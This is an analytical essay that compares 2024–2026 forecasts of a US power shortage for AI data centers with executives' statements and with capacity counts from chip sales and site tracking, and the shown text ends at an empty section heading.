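In January 2024, Morgan Stanley showed little concern about electricity supply. Its *Powering GenAI* (2024) forecast that generative AI would use 224 TWh worldwide in 2027, and the bank did not expect this to "move the needle" for regulated utilities. By September it expected US data center power to grow from 40 GW in 2024 to 79 GW in 2027, as Investing.com reported in *U.S. data center power to nearly double through 2027* (2024). The bank first estimated a shortfall in December.

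The bank sends most of these notes only to clients, so the figures come largely from outlets that quoted them, including the Danish site Ugebrev and the small news site Aigazine. The February 2026 estimate is from the bank's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026), which gives demand and the shortfall but not supply. The supply figure for that month is demand minus the shortfall.

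| Published | Period | Demand (GW) | Supply (GW) | Shortfall (GW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2025–28 | 57 | 18 to 21 | 36 | Ugebrev |
| November 2025 | 2025–28 | 69 | 25 | 44 | Aigazine |
| December 2025 | 2025–28 | 72 | 25 | 47 | Aigazine |
| February 2026 | to 2028 | 74 | 25 | 49 | Morgan Stanley |
| June 2026 | 2026–28 | 68 | 30 | 38 | Waggs |

Up to February 2026, Morgan Stanley's forecast shortfall grew because the bank raised its estimate of demand much more than its estimate of supply, and it raised demand because it expected more chips. Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025) attributes the rise from 44 to 47 GW to stronger sales at Nvidia. The forecast therefore assumes that chipmakers deliver those chips. If a memory shortage held back accelerator production, the power shortfall would shrink even if no new power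 plants were built.

The drop to 38 GW in June is harder to interpret because the new estimate leaves out 2025. Demand fell by 6 GW and supply rose by 5 GW, but some of the change may come from counting fewer years.

Headlines usually gave the larger figure, which is the shortage if developers find no way around the grid. In November 2025 Morgan Stanley expected workarounds to cut the 44 GW shortage to about 13 GW, or up to 20% of what data centers needed, according to *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*. For the 47 GW estimate a month later, Aigazine lists 15 to 20 GW from gas turbines, 5 to 8 GW from fuel cells and 5 to 15 GW from building next to existing power plants. Those sources would leave the country between 4 and 22 GW short, not counting power from any converted bitcoin mines.

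The 11 to 13 GW figure is a fairer test of the bank's forecast than the 38 or 49 GW figures. Morgan Stanley also has a financial interest in the subject. It discloses that it does business with companies its analysts cover, and its January 2024 report recommended 14 stocks that could benefit from AI's demand for power. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 the bank saw the main constraint as the combined effect of local decisions beyond the reach of federal policy.

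### Gartner's date moves to 2030

*Emerging Tech* (Cao, Priestley and colleagues, August 2024), a report for Gartner's clients, forecast that added AI servers would need 500 TWh a year in 2027, 2.6 times the 2023 level. Gartner's summary doesn't specify a region, but the figure only makes sense as a worldwide total, since all US data centers together used little more than 200 TWh in 2025.

That November, Gartner (2024) used the same figure to predict that power shortages would limit the growth of new data centers from 2026, and that 40% of existing AI data centers would be "operationally constrained by power availability" by 2027. The announcement does not define that phrase, which could mean anything from enforced shutdowns to having no room to expand. Without a definition or a published count, nobody will be able to check the 40% prediction in 2027.

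Gartner's estimates of AI electricity use are easier to check. ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators* gives the year-by-year figures behind the 2024 forecast. Gartner (2025) and Gartner (2026) later published much lower ones:

| Published | 2025 (TWh) | 2026 (TWh) | 2027 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 335 | 401 | 500 | not given |
| November 2025 | 93 | not given | not given | 432 |
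| June 2026 | 95 | 175 | 258 | not given |

The 2024 series may include cooling, which the later ones count separately. But that difference can't explain the whole gap. Even adding the cooling and other overhead of every data center in the world to the electricity used by AI servers brings their 2025 total to only 254 TWh, well below the 335 TWh in the earlier forecast.

Gartner's later figures also fit poorly with its prediction that shortages would limit growth from 2026. They show electricity use by AI servers growing 84% in both 2025 and 2026. It might have grown faster with unlimited power, but growth did not slow in the first year of the predicted shortage. Gartner does expect growth to fall to 48% in 2027.

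In June 2026 Gartner stated that AI capacity was "now constrained by power availability". It also moved its predicted date for a general shortage to 2030, when it expected grid supply to be insufficient for further data center construction. It forecast that all data centers would use more than 1,200 TWh that year, up from the 980 TWh it had forecast seven months earlier. The announcement gives no figure for supply, so readers cannot calculate the size of the shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that the demand forecast already allows for supply shortages and for delayed or canceled projects, so Gartner may have counted part of the shortage twice.

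News coverage went further than forecasting insufficient supply. *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* (Amir, 2026) suggested that growth might stop. In November, TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* warned that the AI boom could come to "a grinding halt by 2030". Morgan Stanley's June figures, by contrast, put demand at a little over twice supply.

### The case that demand was exaggerated

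The energy analyst Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of efficiency and renewable power, thought the greater danger was building too much. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, published that May, Lovins (2025) returns to the failed 1999 forecast that Liebreich also recalled and attributes it to the coal industry. Companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and their investors lost money. Lovins feared the AI boom would lead to a repeat costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

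Lovins argued that forecasters were extrapolating from a few hot spots, such as Northern Virginia. National electricity use fell in 2023 and rose only 2% in 2024, while data centers' share of it went from 4.4% to 4.5%. Proposed demand was growing much faster. By February 2025, customers of all kinds had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect 99 GW of new demand, more than the state's record peak of 85.5 GW. Lovins expected that many of the proposed data centers would never be built.

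London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), commissioned by an environmental law group, explains how forecasts of data center demand become inflated. A developer can ask several utilities to serve the same project, because a request costs little and commits it to almost nothing. Utilities have little reason to question these requests, since regulators let them earn a return on what they build. The report calculates that filling all the data centers forecast by US grid operators and large utilities would require the United States to buy 90% of the additional AI chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2030. The country accounted for less than half of demand at the time.

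By that calculation, chips would run short before power did. This is a strong objection to forecasts based on connection requests, but a much weaker one to those of Morgan Stanley and RAND, which start from chip production and so cannot count a project twice. The calculation also depends on how fast the consultants expected chip production to grow, and Morgan Stanley raised its own forecast of chip sales later that year.

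Some of Lovins's case had held up well by 2026. *AI for AI* (2026) puts US data centers at 4.8% of the country's electricity demand in 2025, far below half. TechRepublic found local bottlenecks in August 2026 but no national shortage, which fits his point about hot spots. Many proposals also failed. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 75 projects worth $130 billion were blocked in the first months of 2026. However, their opponents objected to the cost of power and water, so these failures don't show that developers lacked customers.

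Lovins was less accurate about AI itself. He cited an estimate that AI would take 11% of the world's data center power in 2025, but Gartner later put AI servers alone at 21%. Tom's Hardware reports that AI data centers in the United States use about 68 TWh a year, a third of the total for all data centers there. Lovins also wrote that AI's technical efficiency was quadrupling roughly every year. AI servers' electricity use nearly doubled in 2025, so even if he was right, demand for AI grew faster than efficiency.

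Lovins's account of supply partly supports the people he was criticizing. He wrote that gas turbines were sold out for more than six years and that nuclear plants were too slow to help. He concluded that data centers should rely on solar power, wind and batteries, which he expected to make up 93% of new US capacity in 2025. A forecaster who doubted that these sources could power a data center through the night would see the same facts as evidence of a coming shortage.

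It is too early to judge his warning about overbuilding. *Powering AI*, by McKinsey, which advises power companies, calls an excess of data centers unlikely and suggests that building too little may be the greater near-term risk. Shrinking grid reserves and reports in late 2026 of more chips than places to put them support this view. But a gas plant ordered in 2026 will not open until about 2030, so the country could run short of power in 2028 and still have too many power plants a few years later.

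## What company executives said

Executives who buy AI chips by the hundred thousand know whether a lack of power is keeping their own machines idle, which outside forecasters can only estimate. But they also have reasons to shade their answers. Investors would rather hear that a company is growing slowly because it can't build enough to meet demand than because demand is weak. Much of the testimony comes from earnings calls, where executives discuss quarterly results with investors. US law punishes knowingly false statements on these calls but protects most forecasts, so an executive risks more by misstating last quarter's shortage than by misjudging when it will end.

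### Chips, then transformers, then electricity

Elon Musk predicted the earliest shortage. On February 29, 2024, he told a conference held by the German manufacturer Bosch that the shortage of AI chips was giving way to a shortage of electrical transformers, and that by 2025 companies would not find enough electricity to run all their chips. On April 8, in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Musk said the electricity shortage was a year or two away. His predictions therefore placed the shortage between early 2025 and April 2026.

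By autumn 2025 the heads of Microsoft and Amazon were both naming power as a problem, so Musk's timing was good for at least part of the industry. His sequence was less accurate. Transformers were still delaying grid connections in 2026, so they were part of the reason electricity was hard to obtain, not a clearly separate stage. Chips also became scarce again in 2026, which his sequence did not account for because it ended with electricity.

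Musk was raising money for xAI when he made these remarks, and his car company, Tesla, sells large batteries to utilities and data centers. A power shortage would help the battery business, but predicting one could discourage xAI's investors unless they believed Musk could get power faster than his rivals, as xAI later did with on-site turbines in Memphis.

Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* on April 18, 2024, the day Meta released its Llama 3 models. He said the chip shortage was easing and companies would run into energy limits before spending more stopped being worthwhile. He said Meta would probably have built bigger clusters already if it could have got the energy. He gave no date for the limit, but pointed out that nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt training cluster and expected that doing so would take years because power plants and transmission lines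 need permits. The first site reached a gigawatt of IT power about two and a half years later. That timing fits his account, but a wait for chips or builders could also explain it.

### Microsoft runs out of room

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave the first detailed account of a shortage at a particular company. Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 31% in the last quarter of 2024, at the bottom of the range the company had forecast. On the January 29, 2025, earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst called this a little disappointing. "We have been short power and space," Hood said, according to CFO Dive.

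In her fuller answer, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, she distinguished "space" (land and buildings) from "kits" (the equipment that goes inside). By her account, Microsoft was therefore short of buildings with power at the start of 2025, not chips. She did not say how much of the shortage was due to electricity and how much to construction.

Hood also repeatedly forecast when the shortage would end. In January 2025 she expected supply to be roughly in line with near-term demand by the end of June. In April she said the constraints would last beyond June, and in July that they would last through December. On October 29 she moved the date again, to at least the end of the fiscal year in June 2026. CIO Dive quotes her as saying that Microsoft had "been short in Azure" and that revenue could otherwise have been higher. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that as of the July 29, 2026, call, customers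 could expect constraints for the foreseeable future.

Hood was wrong every time about when the shortage would end, but growing delays in getting power were not necessarily the cause. Microsoft was adding capacity quickly, and Azure's growth rose from 31% at the end of 2024 to 40% in early 2026 and 43% the next quarter. Demand kept growing faster than Microsoft had planned for, which could have pushed back the end date for two years even if every building had opened on time.

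Satya Nadella made his remark about chips without "warm shells" two days after the October 2025 call, in a podcast interview with the investor Brad Gerstner. He was answering a question about whether the industry might end up with too much computing, and his reply suited Microsoft, since idle chips are much less alarming if customers are waiting for them. But he was also admitting that Microsoft had bought expensive equipment that was losing value in storage. Executives rarely volunteer such admissions, so his remark is some of the best evidence that a lack of powered space was holding back a large buyer.

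He did not say how many chips were waiting, or for how long. Microsoft may also have caused some of the shortage itself by misjudging demand, whatever the state of the grid. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that the company had canceled leases on a couple of hundred megawatts of US data centers, and by October it was short of space.

### Amazon's qualified answer

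Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave varying explanations for the constraints during 2025. On February 6, he blamed late chip deliveries, shortages of server parts such as motherboards, and power, and predicted that the constraints would start to ease in the second half of the year. By the July call, he considered power the biggest constraint, according to a summary by the software company VectorShift. When an analyst asked on October 30 how constrained Amazon was, Jassy said of the industry as a whole, "Maybe the bottleneck is power," and added that it might move to chips at some point.

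MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had added more than 3.8 GW of capacity in twelve months. Jassy expected to add at least another gigawatt before the end of the year and planned to double total capacity by the end of 2027. He defined capacity as power, data centers and chips together, so these figures don't measure electricity alone.

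On the same call, Jassy said that Amazon was "not constrained in any way" in buying Nvidia's chips. He had a commercial reason to say so, because AWS was promoting its own accelerator, Trainium, as 30% to 40% better value than the alternatives. That pitch would be less convincing if customers thought Amazon was offering Trainium because it couldn't get enough Nvidia chips. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* treats the answer as a surprise, since its author had assumed that chips were the current shortage and that power would be the next one. A few days later, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS, with immediate access to some Nvidia chips. Stratechery wondered whether those chips had been sitting unused, but thought it more likely that Amazon was opening new capacity and had let OpenAI go ahead of other customers.

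Jassy's February prediction that constraints would ease was wrong. In 2026 he wrote on Amazon's website that AWS had added 3.9 GW in 2025 and still had "capacity constraints that yield unserved demand". His October guess that the bottleneck might move to chips did better, but it was hard to get wrong because he said "maybe" twice and gave no date.

AWS sales grew 20% in the quarter Jassy was discussing that October. A year later, growth had risen to 39%, so if power was the binding limit on Amazon in late 2025, it delayed growth but did not cap it.

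### How one company can lack power while another lacks chips

In the same week of 2025, Microsoft was short of buildings with power, while Amazon had no trouble buying Nvidia chips and was earning revenue from new capacity as fast as it could add it. Both accounts can be true because companies order chips and power separately and do not share them with each other.

A chief executive can complain of a shortage that affects one company but not the industry as a whole. Suppose one company has 500,000 accelerators and power for 400,000, while a second has 300,000 accelerators and power for 400,000. The first chief executive will complain about power because 100,000 chips are sitting in a warehouse, and the second will complain about chips because a quarter of the company's power is unused. Together the companies have 800,000 accelerators and enough power to run them all, but some of the chips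 are at the company without spare power.

The first company can fix this by renting the second one's hall, if the hall can cool the first company's racks. Microsoft has done this on a large scale by renting capacity from smaller cloud companies, so it depends on their building schedules as well as its own.

### The calls of October 2026

*Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the quarter covered by its October 28, 2026 call, compared with its own forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the lower figure partly to late deliveries of capacity from third parties, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). "We still have demand that exceeds supply," she said.

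Hood's explanation supports neither side of the argument about power and chips, because late capacity could mean a site without a substation, an unfinished data hall or a supplier still waiting for servers. Azure's growth still rose to 48%, so Microsoft's sales did not suffer much.

Hood had been more specific about memory on April 29, when she forecast capital spending of $190 billion for the year and attributed about $25 billion of it, or 13%, to higher prices for memory chips and other components (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By October her forecast for the year was down to about $170 billion. Nadella brought up memory again that month, but in connection with personal computers. He attributed a 22% fall in sales of devices and Windows licenses to the rising cost of memory and storage, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). These price increases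 are good evidence that memory was scarce, but they don't show that it was scarcer than power, because Hood gave no comparable figure for the cost of getting electricity early.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported in July that Microsoft was giving chips to Copilot, its AI assistant, ahead of Azure's customers. This suggests a change from nine months earlier, when Nadella had chips he could not plug in. But a company has to ration its working chips whether it has too few chips or too few places to run them.

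The next day, October 29, Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year. At 2 kilowatts each, including overhead, they would need 4.5 GW, more than AWS added for all purposes in 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the chips are Trainiums, which draw less power than Nvidia's latest. Either way, Amazon was finding electricity for millions of new chips a year, though Jassy's figure leaves out any chips not yet installed.

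Jassy also expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the call. The plan to double capacity between late 2025 and the end of 2027 implies growth of about 38% a year, so he was forecasting sales growth close to the planned growth in power. He probably would not have done so if he expected electricity to cap the business before 2029. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that AWS had $578 billion of signed orders, up from $200 billion a year earlier, and had sold its capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027.

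| Date of call | Company | What executives said was short | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | Microsoft | Power and buildings | CFO Dive |
| October 29, 2025 | Microsoft | Azure capacity, cause not given | CIO Dive |
| October 30, 2025 | Amazon | "Maybe" power, across the industry | MarketBeat |
| April 29, 2026 | Microsoft | Memory and other parts, through higher prices | SiliconANGLE |
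| October 28, 2026 | Microsoft | Capacity from third parties, cause not given | Herrera |

D'Innocenzio reports that Alphabet's quarterly purchases of property and equipment topped $51 billion, that it used more cash than before, and that its shares plunged that month. Meta's free cash flow turned negative as it raised its spending plan for the year to as much as $145 billion. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. Such spending gives companies more reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply. Signed contracts are better evidence of demand than these statements. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, although its ability to pay depends on its growth.

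### What Nvidia gains from scarce power

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said since at least March 2025 that power limits how much revenue a data center can earn. This is a sales argument, because a customer who can't get more electricity has to replace old Nvidia chips with new ones to add computing. The argument is sound for those customers, but Huang benefits from persuading every customer that they can't get more electricity.

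Nvidia's investors want to hear that power shortages can be overcome, because a real shortage would eventually limit how many chips the company can sell. On the earnings call of November 19, 2025, an analyst asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to name the biggest bottleneck to growth. He said that supply, power and financing were all constraints, but solvable ones. Earlier that month he had told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race, partly because energy there was cheaper, and softened the remark within hours. At the time, Nvidia wanted Washington's permission to sell more advanced chips in China. Huang's statements are consistent with power being scarce, but they do little to show whether it was scarcer than anything else.

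### More chips than anyone can turn on

Musk renewed his prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026, saying that very soon, perhaps later that year, the industry would be making more chips than it could turn on, except in China. He reasoned that chip output was growing exponentially while electricity supply was growing by only a few percent a year. A week earlier, TSMC had said that silicon was the bottleneck.

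Those two growth rates apply to very different amounts of electricity. US power plants produce about 500 GW on average, so 3% growth adds 15 GW a year. AI data centers in the United States use about 68 TWh a year, or an average of less than 8 GW. If that doubled every year, they would need another 8 GW in the first year, 16 GW in the second and 31 GW in the third. Growth in supply would easily cover the first year and nearly cover the second, if nobody else needed the added electricity. By this arithmetic, a national shortage is plausible around 2028 but late 2026 is too early, though local shortages could come sooner.

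The October calls offer little support for Musk's date. Amazon was switching on chips quickly, and Microsoft was paying heavily for memory. Some reports late in the year described more chips than places to put them, so Musk's prediction may turn out to have been right but too early.

Musk proposed moving the computing into orbit, where solar panels get nearly constant sunlight and data centers don't have to wait for a grid connection. On February 2, 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, he wrote that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Three days later, on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, he said it would take 36 months at most and perhaps 30. SpaceX had just asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centers, so his company planned to sell a solution to the shortage he was predicting.

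Musk's prediction that AI computing would be cheaper in orbit than on the ground has a deadline between early 2028 and early 2029, and it looks hard to meet. By the estimates of Epoch AI and of Holbrook and colleagues, a gigawatt of AI computing on the ground costs about $12 billion for everything except servers and networks, plus $5 billion for a dedicated power plant. Moving to orbit can save at most that $17 billion and the cost of fuel. Musk's own plan assumed 100 kilowatts of computing per metric ton of satellite, or 10,000 tons per gigawatt. To break even, SpaceX would have to build and launch the satellites, not counting the servers, for about $1,700 per kilogram. Launch alone on its existing Falcon 9 rocket costs customers around $3,000 per kilogram or more, so the prediction depends on SpaceX's much larger Starship rocket becoming cheap and reliable by then. A long enough wait for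 power on the ground could make orbit worth the extra money, but that would not make Musk's prediction about cost correct.

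## How much capacity was built

AI computing capacity grew much faster from 2024 to 2026 than Epoch AI had forecast in 2024. By late November 2026, the US sites that Epoch AI tracks could draw about 18 GW, roughly double the 9.5 GW that the forecast implied for the end of the year. Those sites are only part of the total. Nobody measures the total directly, so analysts estimate it by counting chips or buildings, and the two methods have different sources of error.

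### Counting chips

The largest estimate is 30 GW, which Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 from worldwide chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei between the start of 2022 and the end of 2025. Most of the sales data came from financial reports. The chips alone would need about 12 GW, which Epoch AI multiplied by 2.5 to account for the rest of the data center. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), published the same month, gives "over 10 gigawatts" for the hardware, which is consistent with the 12 GW figure.

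Epoch AI based the multiplier on Nvidia's GB200 systems, but it also fits older equipment. By Patel and colleagues' figures, an H100 cluster needs about 1,740 watts of facility power for each 700-watt chip, or 2.5 times the chip's own power. The multiplier may be too high for Google and Amazon, which design their own chips and tend to run more efficient data centers.

A bigger problem is that the estimate counts every chip sold as running, so it would not show whether chips were sitting unused for lack of power. If capacity doubles every year and chips take three months to install, about 5 GW of the 30 GW was not yet installed at the end of 2025. The total also includes any chips that have since failed or been retired.

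Gartner's estimate that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025, an average of 10.8 GW, provides a rough check. If capacity doubled during the year to reach 30 GW, it averaged about 22 GW, of which about 15 GW was for computing equipment. The servers would then have run at about 70% of their rated power, in the middle of Epoch AI's usual range of 60–80%. This agreement is weaker evidence if Gartner also started from chip shipments.

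### Counting buildings

Epoch AI's other count is based on satellite images, permits and company statements. It has grown from 96 sites to 99, with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The researchers estimate IT power mostly from visible cooling equipment. They expect their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time, and their opening dates to be within six months 80% of the time. The database leaves out most sites below about 100 MW and many that opened before 2024.

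Data Epoch AI published in September 2026 gives dated capacity figures for each site, so total capacity can be calculated for earlier dates. At the end of 2025, 36 US sites had a combined 5.7 GW of IT power, up from 1.8 GW a year earlier. Sites in other countries had another 0.6 GW. Across the whole database, facility power is about 1.3 times IT power, which would put the US sites at 7.5 GW of facility power and all the sites at a little over 8 GW.

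That is far below the 30 GW from chip sales, mainly because the database is only a sample and is thinnest for older sites.

Both methods are better than counting announcements. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, give the example of Cloudburst, a Texas developer that announced a 1.2 GW campus and planned to open 50 MW of it in 2026. Some public trackers list the whole 1.2 GW as due that year. If only the 50 MW opens, those trackers will record a shortfall of 1,150 MW, even though the developer never promised to build that capacity by then.

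The same problem affects forecasts of how much data center capacity the United States would add in 2026. The research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW but found only 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis, where Knuhtsen and colleagues work, counted more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. In June, Ontiveros and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, forecast that US data centers of all kinds would add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030.

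SemiAnalysis, which sells the models behind these forecasts, says its forecast for the end of 2026 changed over six months by only about 1% for hyperscalers' own buildings and less than 5% for leased ones. A stable forecast can still be wrong, but Epoch AI's data makes a 5 GW year look unlikely. Total capacity at the sites it tracks worldwide, most of them in the United States, rose by about 9 GW of IT power, or 12 GW of facility power, in the first eleven months of 2026. Some of the increase comes from sites Epoch AI added to its database late in the year, which may have opened earlier.

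Another supplier, Bloom Energy, made a forecast close to the 21 GW. The company, which sells fuel cells for on-site power, estimated that US data centers would grow from 80 GW in 2025 to about 150 GW by 2028, an average of 23 GW a year, according to Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026). The 80 GW must be some measure of capacity, since US data centers used only a little over 200 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 23 GW. Neither forecast separates AI from other computing, so neither can be used to test a forecast about AI alone.

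### The largest single site

Epoch AI's September analysis found that the size of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The last two rows of this table come from its later updates.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI | 278 |
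| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI | 946 |
| Early November 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI | 1,246 |

The trend rests on only six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. When the researchers varied the dates and power figures within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on November 6, so the extra 300 MW in the latest figure may partly be a revised estimate instead of new equipment. Taken at face value, that figure implies that the record doubled about every eleven and a half months between August 2024 and November 2026, which is slightly slower than the September trend but well within its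 uncertainty.

Computing capacity at the largest site grew faster than its power. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capacity had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Power grew 2.3-fold a year, so computing per watt rose by a little over 40% a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate estimate of gains in hardware efficiency.

The plans for 2028 show the first possible sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027, roughly on trend. But the three sites it expects to set records in 2028 are only about half as large as they would be on trend. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028. Growth across the projected sites is about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because construction plans change and a slower trend within the margin of error would fit all the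 sites.

These plans count against Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 10 GW training cluster around 2028. The top of Epoch AI's range for May 2028 is about 8 GW. A developer could still reach 10 GW by linking several sites, but no single campus in the database is due to come close by then. It is unclear whether power is the obstacle, because developers may have decided that several 2 GW sites are cheaper or safer than one 10 GW site.

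### Stargate

Stargate, the $500 billion project involving OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, shows how far planned capacity can exceed running capacity. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the planned facility power of the project's seven US sites at over 9 GW by 2029. Only 0.3 GW was running at the time, all in Abilene.

Epoch AI first estimated the running capacity at 0.6 GW. Satellite images from March showed four buildings that looked complete, but Oracle then posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched the IT power of only two of them. Epoch AI halved its estimate on April 23. Cooling equipment on a finished building shows only that it could hold running servers. The researchers also count the cars parked outside, since a building still being fitted out tends to have fewer than one in full operation.

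According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, bringing the site to 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW of facility power. Oracle had given no date for those two, so Epoch AI inferred one from how long an earlier building had taken to go from a similar stage to full operation. The confirmed figure, for the six delivered buildings, is about 0.9 GW of facility power.

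In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. According to the later timeline, Abilene reached that level about four months late. Its capacity still quadrupled in less than a year.

Most of Stargate remains to be built. Five other sites account for about 8 GW of the plan, and in April Epoch AI expected all five to be finished in the last quarter of 2028, though some of their buildings should open earlier. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the 2.2 GW site in New Mexico to be delayed until 2029, which would leave the project with a little over 7 GW at the end of 2028 even if everything else is on time.

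OpenAI counts the capacity it has secured, including capacity that is not yet running. In January 2025 it committed to securing 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) announced that the company had already passed that target. At the time, 0.3 GW was running at the Stargate sites, and only that figure belongs in a count of capacity built.

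### The forecast against the record

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put North American AI capacity at 3 GW at the end of 2023 and projected about 30 GW by 2030, an average growth rate of 47% a year. It gave no figures for the years between, so the forecast path in this table applies the average rate to each year. The table also shows the US sites in Epoch AI's database. All figures are facility power.

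| Date | 2024 forecast, North America (GW) | US sites in Epoch AI's database (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 3.0 | not calculated |
| End of 2024 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| August 2025 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| End of 2025 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| End of 2026 | 9.5 | about 18 (late November) |

The 18 GW figure is based on the assumption that a tenth of the 20.4 GW in the database is outside the United States, the same share as at the end of 2025. The conclusion would hold even if a third were abroad, because the US sites would still have nearly 14 GW.

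The 2024 figure is low because the database has gaps. It is lower than what SemiAnalysis had counted across North America a year earlier, so growth measured within the database is exaggerated. It is safer to compare SemiAnalysis's 3 GW, which was meant to cover all North American AI data centers, with the database's incomplete 18 GW for late 2026. This comparison understates growth but still gives about 87% a year, nearly twice the forecast rate.

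Chip sales support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world had 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year. At 1,700 watts each, they would have needed 2.6 to 6 GW. To reach 30 GW two years later, that figure would have to grow 2.2-fold to 3.4-fold a year. The lower end is more likely, because many of those chips were older models that needed more power for the same computing.

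EPRI's estimate doesn't fit with the others. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI put US AI capacity at 5 GW, below the 5.7 GW on the forecast path. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes the 5 GW as the country's total AI power capacity. But the US sites in Epoch AI's database had 4.8 GW that month, and they were only part of the total.

The chip count suggests that US capacity was about twice EPRI's figure of 5 GW. If capacity was doubling each year, the chips sold by the end of August 2025 would have needed about 24 GW worldwide, or about 20 GW after allowing three months for installation. In its work with EPRI, Epoch AI had assumed that the United States had half of the world's AI capacity, which gives a US total of about 10 GW. Different dates and slow installation therefore can't explain the gap, and the 5 GW figure was probably too low. Epoch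 AI called it an estimate, and it was used mainly as a starting point for projections to 2030.

On the same assumption, the United States had about 15 GW of AI chips by the end of 2025, more than twice the forecast path. "US capacity" here means capacity located in the country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available through the cloud. A company in one country can rent chips in another.

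Growth therefore ran well ahead of the 2024 forecast and showed no sign of slowing as of November 2026. Some of this was foreseeable, since Epoch AI noted at the time that SemiAnalysis and Goldman Sachs both expected AI power demand to more than double during 2024. But Epoch AI questioned how long that pace could last, because growth was starting from such a small base. If US capacity doubles again by the end of 2027, it will pass the 30 GW forecast for 2030.

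The higher forecasts look better. The 96 sites have 19.6 GW and an estimated 46% of the world's computing, which implies about 43 GW worldwide in late 2026, though the uncertainty in that share gives a range of 25 to 65 GW. Reaching RAND's forecast of 68 GW for 2027 would then take growth of about 60% in a year, slower than the recent pace. The equivalent worldwide figure for IT power is 33 GW, not far below the 40 GW SemiAnalysis predicted in 2024 for AI in 2026. Reaching Anthropic's figure of at least 50 GW in the United States by 2028 would take growth of about 65% a year from the 18 GW at tracked sites, or less if measured from the true total.

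Lao Mein's figure of 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States by the end of 2026 was probably too low. Epoch AI put worldwide sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025. If half were in the United States, the country started 2026 with about 10 million, and a 50% increase would have been enough to reach 15 million.

### Why fast growth doesn't settle the question

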